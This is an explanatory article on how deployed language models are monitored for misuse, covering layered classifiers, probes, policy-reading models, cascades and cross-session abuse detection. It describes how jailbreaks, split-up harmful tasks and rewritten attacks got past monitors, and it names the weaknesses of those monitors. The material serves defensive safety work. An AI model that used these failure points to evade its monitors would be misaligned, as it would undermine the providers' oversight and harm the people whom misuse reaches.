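# Layered classifiers and cross-conversation abuse detection in deployed language models

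## What is monitored, and why is rare misuse hard to find?

A large language model is a program that answers written requests with text and, increasingly, with actions on a computer. The companies that run the best-known models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), each publish a usage policy that prohibits uses such as fraud, malicious software and the sexual exploitation of children. Monitoring means detecting violations of these policies. Most of it is automatic because there is too much traffic for staff to read. Anthropic reports in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that its checks must process trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

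The basic tool is the classifier, a model that scores text for a defined kind of harm. Providers run several classifiers, along with systems that summarise traffic or link accounts. They need more than one kind of check because misuse is so rare that even a good classifier flags mostly innocent people, and because some misuse is visible only across several requests that are each harmless on their own.

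### The path of a request

When someone types a request into a chat app, the request and the model's response make up one exchange. The first safeguard is the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline certain requests. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) call this trained refusal brittle in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, citing several earlier papers in which researchers got harmful content out of models trained to refuse. Deployers therefore add an external monitor, a separate system that reads the traffic and can interrupt it.

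Anthropic's external checks start during the conversation. Several classifiers run at once, each a Claude model prompted or specially trained to detect one type of violation. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words). In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the answer altogether. A classifier that runs while the model answers and can stop the answer is called a blocking classifier.

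A user may notice a safety check only as a pause. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes one that can run before an answer appears in ChatGPT, in the coding tool Codex or through OpenAI's programming interface. A safe answer arrives late, and the product may withhold an unsafe one. According to OpenAI, a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

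Other checks, known as offline monitoring, run after the answer has been sent, so they can flag it but not block it. By then it may be too late, because some harm takes only seconds and, as Pramod and colleagues point out, nobody can recall stolen data. But a later check can take more time and compare one exchange with many others. Anthropic groups conversations into broad topics, and it summarises single interactions and then analyses those summaries for each account. It also compares sudden spikes in an account's activity with normal use.

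The next step is human review. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked when Anthropic first let Claude operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. A reviewer began with a machine-written summary of one user's activity. If the summary pointed to a possible violation, the reviewer opened the exchanges it cited and a random sample of others. Only a confirmed violation led to action against the account, such as a warning or a ban.

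### Chat app, direct access, cloud

That path fits a chat app best, because there the provider controls everything from the sign-up page to the model. For instance, Anthropic can compare digital fingerprints of images uploaded to its own products with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

Many requests instead arrive through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model. The account belongs to an organisation, and the provider may know nothing about the organisation's users who type the requests. When it introduced GPT-5, OpenAI began to sort API requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reached the high-risk thresholds got an error and a warning email. If the requests continued past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cut off the whole organisation's access to the model. Because one user's misuse could make a business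 lose access, OpenAI recommends but does not require that developers attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a scrambled string, unique to each end user, that lets OpenAI trace misuse to one person without learning their name or email address.

Developers also take on part of the work. Anthropic applies its own safety training and detection across its platform, but believes that developers are best placed to handle a product's particular risks because they control its design and who uses it. It has advised them to run a moderation check on every end user's prompt before it reaches Claude and to set up their own human review.

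When a cloud company sells access to a model, that company may run the checks instead of the model's developer. On Azure, Microsoft classifies prompts and answers, looks at how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic and how severe it is, and may have its employees review what the software flags. Customers whom Microsoft has approved for "modified abuse monitoring" are exempt from human review.

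Which company monitors a model for abuse can depend on where the customer buys it. Google Cloud, in *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, requires customers of Claude Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS instead keeps the traffic, runs the offline detection, may have people review what a classifier has flagged, and does not pass the text to the model's maker. A person who uses Fable 5 both through AWS and directly from Anthropic therefore leaves part of the record with each company, and neither can read the two parts together unless they exchange information in some other way.

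Rules also vary within a single cloud. Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for the third-party models it designates "Advanced AI". For most of its own models, it may log prompts only after a classifier flags suspicious activity, and it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from that logging by default. These terms also change quickly. As late as June 2026, AWS described its abuse detection as fully automated, with no human review of prompts or responses.

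### Why most flags are false

A check can miss harmful cases or flag harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A classifier usually produces a score, and the provider picks the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate.

Neither number tells a reviewer what she will find when she opens a flagged conversation. For that she needs precision, the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful, and precision depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful:

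precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If 1 in 10,000 of 10 million conversations is harmful, there are 1,000 harmful conversations and 9,999,000 harmless ones. A check with 80% recall flags 800 of the harmful ones. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.8% of the flagged conversations are harmful (the check's precision). A reviewer would read about 125 harmless conversations for each harmful one. In the table, recall stays at 80% and only the false-positive rate changes.

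| False-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | about 1,000,000 | 0.08% |
| 1% | 800 | about 100,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.05% | 800 | about 5,000 | 14% |
| 0.008% | 800 | about 800 | 50% |

Higher recall barely improves precision. A check that caught all 1,000 harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate would still have a precision of about 1%. For half of all flags to be correct, the check can wrongly flag no more than about one in 12,500 harmless conversations.

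The base rate in this example is invented but plausible. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) reports that, in a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, 0.04% contained self-harm content and 0.017% contained hateful content involving threats. Milder categories were more common. In a separate experiment on OpenAI's live traffic, about 3.4% of randomly chosen samples received at least one undesired label, most often for sexual content. Traffic from 2022 is a poor guide to today's, and the gravest requests, such as for help with a biological weapon, are presumably much rarer than rude ones.

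Accuracy is also a poor measure when misuse is rare. A check that flagged nothing would classify 99.99% of the conversations in the example correctly. Markov and colleagues had this problem when they audited their annotators, who agreed with the auditors on nearly everything because nearly everything was harmless. The team switched to scoring the annotators, for each category, on ten samples that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model rated as more likely undesired than not.

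Benchmarks have the opposite problem, because their makers fill them with misuse in order to study it. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid F1, a common score that combines precision and recall and changes with the share of harmful cases. They instead report recall at a false-positive rate below 10%, reasoning that a deployer has a fixed budget for false alarms. This is a fair way to compare monitors, but it overstates how well they would perform in deployment, as the first row of the table shows. The same caution applies to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), in which an ordinary monitor caught essentially every attack that stayed within one session, at a false-positive rate of 5% per session. On the traffic in the example, that rate would produce half a million false alarms.

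### Exchange, session, account, group

All these rates depend on what counts as one case. The smallest unit is the exchange. A classifier that must block an answer partway through can use little beyond that exchange and what came earlier in the same conversation.

A session is one conversation, or one run of an agent (a model that works through a task in a loop, using tools such as email or a web browser). The model does not carry context from one session to the next. Judging a whole session also means deciding when to flag it. Pramod and colleagues describe a long agent run that ends in the theft of passwords. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen data out at message 68. A flag at message 1 would have interrupted the run before anything had gone wrong, and a flag at message 71 would have been too late to stop the theft.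 Their scoring gives credit only if the first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal.

The account is the next unit up, where providers issue warnings and bans. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much providers judge at this level. *The Violation State* (2026) reports a small test in which more than 30 separate ChatGPT sessions triggered copyright refusals. Every new session started with the same behaviour as the last, and no account warning arrived. The paper takes this as a sign that ChatGPT's safeguards work only within a session, though it acknowledges that account-level systems might operate over longer periods. The evidence is weak because copyright refusals are minor matters and outsiders cannot see a risk score that has not yet led to any action. OpenAI does keep such a tally for at least its API customers, since its rules for them count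 repeated hits by the same organisation.

False positives also accumulate across an account's sessions. Suppose a provider treated an account as suspicious as soon as one of its sessions was flagged. If the false-positive rate were 1% per session and errors were independent, an innocent customer with 100 sessions would have a 63% chance of coming under suspicion. The chance would be higher for heavier users. Providers therefore have to weigh how many flags an account has, how serious they are and how they relate to one another.

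In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose a detector that gathers evidence under one user ID, but they do not cover people who spread their activity over several IDs. Brown and colleagues take up that case. They argue that a monitor that scores one context at a time cannot detect such misuse, because no single context contains the evidence. They point to a campaign against thirty targets that Anthropic identified by piecing together evidence from separate sessions and disclosed in 2025.

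### Harm that no single exchange contains

Aggregate harm is harm that becomes visible only when someone looks at several individually harmless exchanges together. In the standard example, from Sumers and colleagues, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing whether the interface works, or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking visitors' clicks. The request and the response are identical in both cases.

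A more accurate exchange-level classifier would not solve this, because its input would still be a single exchange. Adding up its scores would not help either, because the correct score for a click on a button is low. A thousand low scores from a click farm look the same as a thousand from harmless clicks, since the scores leave out the pattern of use that distinguishes them.

Isak and Dressman give a general form. Let T be a harmful task, and let someone divide it into parts c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, each of them harmless-looking, such that

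c₁ ∪ c₂ ∪ … ∪ cₙ = T.

Each part goes to a new session. The model has no memory of the other sessions, but the person behind them keeps all the results. Pramod and colleagues give nearly the same formulation for requests within one session. They also state explicitly that the parts together are enough to achieve the harmful aim and that no part is enough alone, a condition that appears in the text around the formula above but not in the formula itself.

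Pramod and colleagues define a part as a request, while Isak and Dressman define it as something the model has produced, such as a web page or a piece of code. Isak and Dressman prefer their definition because a user can give any reason for a request, whereas the output itself can be inspected.

The formula also fits aggregate harms that combine different pieces better than those that repeat the same one. A click farm does harm by repetition, but repeated elements add nothing to a union of sets. A detector that records only which pieces an account has obtained, like the one in *Magnet*, would therefore miss the click farm on its own, while one that counts events could miss a task in which each piece occurs once. Harmless people collect pieces too. A web developer may build a login page one week and a program that sends email the next, and both could be used in a fraud. Knowledge or work that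 can serve both legitimate and harmful ends is called dual use. It brings the base-rate problem back at the level of the account, since honest developers far outnumber fraudsters.

### From single messages to patterns

Early moderation models judged individual pieces of text. The system that Markov and colleagues described in 2022, which OpenAI offered to developers as its Moderation endpoint, estimated whether a text violated each of eight categories, from harassment to graphic violence. A year later, in *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) listed the shortcomings of such tools when developers used them to monitor a chatbot: they did not distinguish the user's words from the model's, they enforced one fixed policy, and they ran on small models. Llama Guard, which Meta released for anyone to download, judges prompts and responses as separate tasks. Its input includes the list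 of forbidden categories, so a developer can change the policy without retraining. It can read a conversation of several turns, but its verdict covers only that conversation. By early 2025 Anthropic was summarising each user's activity across many interactions, and in 2026 Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps suspicious material from earlier traffic and compares new requests with it across accounts. A stateful monitor uses evidence from earlier traffic to judge new requests, so someone must store that evidence.

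## How is a safety classifier built and trained?

Traditionally, staff build a classifier by collecting thousands of examples, labelling each one as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and training a model on them. As OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifier never receives the policy itself and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. Collecting enough examples takes time, and staff have to retrain the classifier whenever the policy changes. For the rarest harms, there may be hardly any real examples to collect.

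Developers can get around this by having a language model write the examples, training a much smaller classifier on the activations of the model that is answering, or building a classifier that takes the policy as input each time it classifies a text.

### Training data from a list of rules

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which the company has since replaced, were trained on examples written by a language model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. One constitution, for chemical weapons, lists as harmful obtaining, producing, formulating and weaponising the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as evading export controls and suppliers' checks. The harmless list is much longer and includes ordinary chemistry,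 such as how soap is made, and unrelated topics, such as workout plans.

The harmless list also includes counterfeiting money and hacking into hospitals, because this classifier only has to recognise chemical weapons. Other safeguards have to deal with other crimes. A few entries, such as the purification of natural gas, share words with the harmful list, presumably so that the classifier does not learn to block every mention of purification.

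Next, a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse, writes requests for the categories on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Even this model sometimes refuses, so another model filters out the refusals. The team then creates more examples with software that translates and paraphrases the originals, varies the system prompt and applies known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Each variant keeps its original label because its meaning hasn't changed. The team also adds a pool of harmless requests and answers collected from contractors, not users.

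Adding examples from the harmless list to the contractors' pool improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%, probably because a classifier that can tell a harmless chemistry question from a dangerous one can run at a lower threshold without blocking more legitimate users. More data, more varied data and a larger classifier generally helped too, but bad examples made the classifier worse. For the chemical-weapons system, the team left out data from automated red teaming, in which a model invents new attacks, because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories.

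### Scoring the request and the answer

The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to answer one question, whether an input is harmful. A template combines the whole input with this question and ends with an unfinished reply for the model to complete. The classifier also blocks requests to disguise the answer so that a check on the answer alone would miss the harm.

The output classifier has to work while the user is already reading. It produces a score after every token, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. To train it, Sharma and colleagues take a complete answer of T tokens with a label y, which is 1 if the answer as a whole is harmful and 0 if it is not. The classifier learns to predict y from every opening portion of the answer, by minimising

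L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Here pₜ is the estimated probability, after the first t tokens, that the whole answer is harmful. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as pₜ moves away from the label. L_NTP is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly. It keeps the model from drifting too far from its original training, and λ sets its weight.

The obvious choice for pₜ is the classifier's raw score at that token, sₜ. In use, however, one high score ends the answer and nothing later can undo it, so what counts is the highest score so far. Training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, because at each step only the highest-scoring token affects the classifier's weights. The team therefore moves gradually from one to the other:

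pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ),

with ω rising from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

A classifier that stops an answer partway may do so only after the user has seen harmful text. The team checked this on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. When the output classifier blocked an answer, they cut the text at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 1.17% of the attempts, the text before the cut was already harmful. During the human tests, a separate software fault sometimes sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One report that at first looked like a complete break of the system depended on this fault.

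### Two systems, two tests

The best-known results in the paper come from two different systems. The first was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they guarded the same model. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws, and about 183 actively took part.

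The participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise needs correct help with many steps and cannot tell which answers are wrong. Each participant tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report. A language model graded the answers against a list of key points drawn from a helpful-only model's answers. An answer counted as a success if its score was at least half the helpful-only model's average.

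None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the team required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no participant succeeded on more than six questions, even when all of that participant's reports were combined. The team estimates the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The team warns that this estimate may be too high because its calibration relies on participants' self-reported hours.

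This result is strong, but the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version, with a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, did better on a sample of the participants' prompts. However, they had written those prompts to defeat the prototype. Anthropic's later post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions a bug bounty in which someone found one universal jailbreak. The post does not identify the programme, so this may have been a different one.

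The second system covered only chemical weapons and used versions of the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku as classifiers to guard a newer release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For an automated test, the team combined known and new jailbreak techniques into attacks on ten questions, discarded attacks that failed even on a helpful-only model, and set aside 5,681 that used techniques absent from the training data. Of these, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and fewer than 5% with them (4.4%, according to Anthropic's later post). A fixed collection of attacks cannot adapt to the defence as a determined person would, so the result probably overstates the protection.

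On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. At that rate, the 10 million conversations in the earlier example would produce about 38,000 wrongful refusals, compared with 1,000 harmful conversations. The classifiers blocked a larger share of real user questions about chemistry, 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science exam. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, so the team attributes the mistakes to limited ability and expects them to become rarer.

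The classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7%, and most of the increase went to processing input. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, the average input, including earlier conversation and attached material, was about 19,300 tokens long, and the average answer was about 600. About 97% of the text that the two classifiers processed was therefore input that the main model had to process anyway.

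### Probes

A probe avoids that second reading. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activations. The model uses them to compute its answer and then normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results for each token and averages over all tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ, summed over j = 1, …, n,

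where xⱼ is the list of activations for token j at one chosen layer, w is the list of weights and n is the number of tokens. To train the probe, engineers run labelled examples through the model, save the activations and adjust w until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low.

The model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds only this small sum. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, put the cost of running a probe at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of using a language model as a monitor. However, a probe works only with the model it was made for, because its weights are meaningless when applied to another model's activations. Customers who use a model through an API cannot build a probe for it unless the provider gives them the activations.

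Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to identify because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The training set had only 3,175 examples, all but 41 of them short prompts. The team then tested the probes on traffic unlike the training data, including conversations of several turns and inputs of close to a million tokens, mostly program code.

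The simple linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens scores +5 per token, and the 900,000 tokens of ordinary code around it score −1 each. The average over the whole input is then almost exactly −1. In the test, this probe missed 99% of the long attacks.

| Monitor | Harmless long inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
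|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs too | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

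An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it still averages over the whole input and missed most of the long attacks. A probe that uses the highest moving average instead can flag an input because of a single suspicious passage. However, long harmless inputs have many more chances to contain a passage that scores high by accident, and this probe flagged nearly 14% of them. The team selected a design that combines the two ideas by computing an attention-weighted average within every ten-token window and using the highest.

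Training on long inputs works about as well, but it multiplied the cost of training by 22 because their activations do not fit in the chips' memory. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best had a weighted error of 2.53%, about the same as the team's own design.

Better designs helped less with other changes in traffic. The selected probe missed 26% of the attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten to look innocent. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

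Whether a probe can match a language model depends on how errors are weighted. The last column of the table weights false flags on ordinary traffic far more heavily than missed attacks, since almost all real traffic is harmless. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro both did better than every probe, although the paper's text says that one probe beat all the language models. When the team gave missed attacks even less weight and reset the thresholds, the selected probe did better than both, with an error of 0.88% against 1.32% for Flash and 0.94% for Pro.

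The selected probe should not block anything on its own, because it flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which would be 70,000 false flags in 10 million. The team got better results by consulting Flash only when the probe's score fell between two thresholds, which happened for fewer than 10% of prompts. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide enough that the gain in accuracy could be due to chance, but the saving is too large to be. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, and Anthropic's current system also starts with a probe.

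### Classifiers that read the policy

Constitutional Classifiers and probes learn a fixed definition of harm. A policy-reading classifier instead receives the policy along with the text to judge, much as Llama Guard receives its list of categories. OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, and anyone can download them. A gaming forum could give the model a rule about posts that discuss cheating, and a shop could give the same model a rule about fake reviews. Before giving a verdict, the model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, which the developer can read.

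The models were developed from an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts, so this method also needs labelled data, but not a new set for each policy. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with a strict policy, has Safety Reasoner apply that policy carefully, and adjusts the policy as the company learns which risks are real. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute.

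To measure accuracy, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model judged it correctly under every policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a score of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. The open model from which OpenAI made the larger classifier scored 32.5%, so the special training clearly helped. The scores are low partly because of the scoring rule. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time.

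OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. The written reasoning can also contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. A developer can use it to look for misunderstandings but cannot assume that it explains why the model flagged a text.

Several models released in 2026 are designed to provide this flexibility with less computation. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a model with 3 billion parameters that takes a question about a text or image and returns a single score. Its makers report that it matches or beats models nearly seven times its size on text-safety benchmarks. But the model answers only one question per run, so *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had to run it ten times per post to cover the ten categories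 of harm in the social network Bluesky's policy.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repetition by putting all the labels into the input and scoring them in one pass. The model has only 0.3 billion parameters, and the paper reports up to 16 times the throughput of much larger classifiers at similar accuracy. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model that accepts a free-text policy and can give either a quick verdict for filtering live traffic or a slower one with reasons for audits. The performance claims for Shieldstral and GLiGuard come from their developers' own benchmarks, which do not show how many false flags either model would produce on real traffic.

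### Cost, updates and labelled data

| | Added computing cost | To change the policy | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on examples | 23.7% for the system of Sharma and colleagues | Revise the rules, generate new examples, retrain | A large set, which a language model can write |
| Probe | Close to zero | Label new examples and retrain a very small model; repeat for each new main model | 3,175 examples in the study by Kramár and colleagues |
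| Policy-reading classifier | Up to 16% of all computing in some OpenAI launches | Edit the text | None for a new policy, but expert verdicts to train the model and examples to test it |

The two percentages are not directly comparable because Sharma and colleagues give the extra compute relative to the unguarded model, while OpenAI gives safety's share of total compute. Measured the first way, OpenAI's 16% would be about 19%. OpenAI lowers its figure by using small classifiers in some fields to choose which texts Safety Reasoner examines.

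One method can also supply training data for another. Sharma and colleagues note that examples generated from a constitution can train either a probe or a full classifier. A provider facing a new kind of misuse could start with a written policy, because it has no examples yet, and later use the examples it collects to train a classifier that takes less compute to run.

Training a classifier is worthwhile when the definition of harm is stable. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained chemical-weapons classifiers with three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, that were only prompted for the task. One of the prompts included 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, caused fewer extra refusals and cost less to run.

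Editing a policy is quick, but it does not necessarily make a monitor more accurate. Kramár and colleagues wrote eight alternatives to the prompt that their Gemini monitors used, some of them specifically to correct observed mistakes. Some versions caught more attacks and others raised fewer false alarms, but none improved on the original in both respects. A provider that rewrites its policy therefore needs labelled examples, at least to check whether the new wording has made the classifier more accurate or just stricter.

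## How are classifiers combined into layers?

A classifier accurate enough to block answers usually takes too much compute to run on every exchange, while a lightweight one flags too many harmless users to block anything by itself. Providers therefore run several checks and decide what happens when each one flags something. In a cascade, a lightweight check screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a more compute-intensive check, which decides whether to block. In a parallel arrangement, both checks run on everything and either one can block.

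Kramár and colleagues trace classifier cascades to a 2001 system for finding objects in images. A quick first step discarded most of the candidates, so the slower steps ran only on the rest.

### Cascades and parallel checks

If the first check costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share p of the exchanges, the average cost of a cascade is

c₁ + p · c₂.

Two checks can run in parallel on all traffic, or in a cascade, where the second check runs only on traffic that the first escalates. Suppose the first check uses a tenth as much compute per input as the second and escalates 5% of traffic. The cascade then uses 15% as much compute as running the second check on everything, and the parallel arrangement uses 110% as much.

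The two arrangements also make different mistakes. Take a first check with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and a second with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. A cascade blocks only what both checks flag, so its rates are products:

recall = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

false-positive rate = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%

Parallel checks miss a harmful case only if both miss it, and they let a harmless one through only if neither flags it:

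recall = 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 99.5%

false-positive rate = 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 5.95%

The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 10 million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful.

| | Harmful conversations blocked | Harmless conversations blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 950 | about 500,000 | 0.2% |
| Second check alone | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Cascade | 855 | about 5,000 | 15% |
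| Parallel | 995 | about 595,000 | 0.2% |

Compared with the second check alone, the cascade misses 45 more harmful conversations but wrongly flags about 95,000 fewer harmless ones. Its recall can never exceed that of the first check, because only conversations flagged by the first check reach the second. Engineers therefore set the first check's threshold low. A first check with 99% recall would raise the cascade's recall to 89.1% but would also escalate more traffic.

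All these products assume that the two checks err independently, meaning that the second check is right as often on the cases the first got wrong as on all the others. But checks trained on similar examples tend to share weaknesses. The parallel arrangement catches 995 harmful conversations because the second check catches 45 of the 50 that the first one misses. If the second check shares the weaknesses that caused those misses, it may catch none of the 50, and recall falls back to 95%.

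In a cascade, shared weaknesses mainly hurt harmless users. For example, both checks may flag a toxicologist's question. In the worst case, every false alarm of the second check is also a false alarm of the first. The false-positive rate is then 1%, and the cascade blocks about 100,000 harmless conversations instead of 5,000. Average recall depends little on whether the checks' errors are independent, since it must lie between 85% and 90% either way. But an average over past attacks is a poor guide to how the cascade will perform against someone who keeps searching for a request that every layer misses.

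### Judging an answer together with its request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's second-generation system, which uses a cascade. The previous system ran one classifier on the request and another on the answer. In further tests, attackers got past both by splitting or disguising harmful content so that neither detected it.

An answer is often ambiguous without its request. "Heat it gently for an hour with the lid on" could be about soup or a poison. The team therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier that reads both the request and the answer. It scores the request first, then scores each new batch of tokens as the model writes, in the context of everything before it. This is practical because the classifier stores its computations on the earlier text instead of repeating them. The team's existing input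 classifier worked well on whole exchanges without special training.

To compare the two designs, Anthropic again paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, this time with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic set both systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions and each of those answers scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's.

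Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older system in 695,000 queries and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000, which is less than half as many per query. Four of the 13 attacks on the older system worked on all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

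These counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models, but the team considers this unimportant because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older system, in which a smaller model had read the answers.

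### Escalating instead of refusing

To reduce compute, the team put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. It used about a third as much compute, and its threshold was low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. About 10% of traffic went on to the main classifier. A flag led only to this second check, so a user whose harmless question was flagged would normally notice nothing.

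If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute, the formula gives 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from a newer base model and more efficient software, which had already cut the main classifier's compute by a factor of three. The cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

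Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. None of the five worked on all eight questions. However, expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The first stage accounted for most of the computation, so the team replaced it with a probe, which adds almost none. Making the second stage more efficient would have saved little.

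### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

The probe has to give a score after every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless explanation, and only one goes on to something dangerous. The shared opening appears once with the label "harmful" and once with "harmless". Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout this harmless opening.

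Anthropic's 2025 classifiers dealt with this by moving gradually from the current score to the highest score so far. The new probe uses two other techniques. The first, logit smoothing, averages the raw score z over the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M.

A raw score, or logit, is positive when the estimated probability of harm is above one half. Smoothing prevents a single token that scores high by accident from causing the whole exchange to be flagged. The team used a window of M = 16 tokens; both shorter and much longer windows did worse. In deployment, the probe instead uses an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires the system to store only one number.

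The second technique, a softmax-weighted loss, decides how much each position in the text counts during training:

L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) ÷ Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

Both sums run over all positions with a full window. The function σ turns a raw score into a probability, and BCE is the same penalty as before. The parameter τ, which the team set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores.

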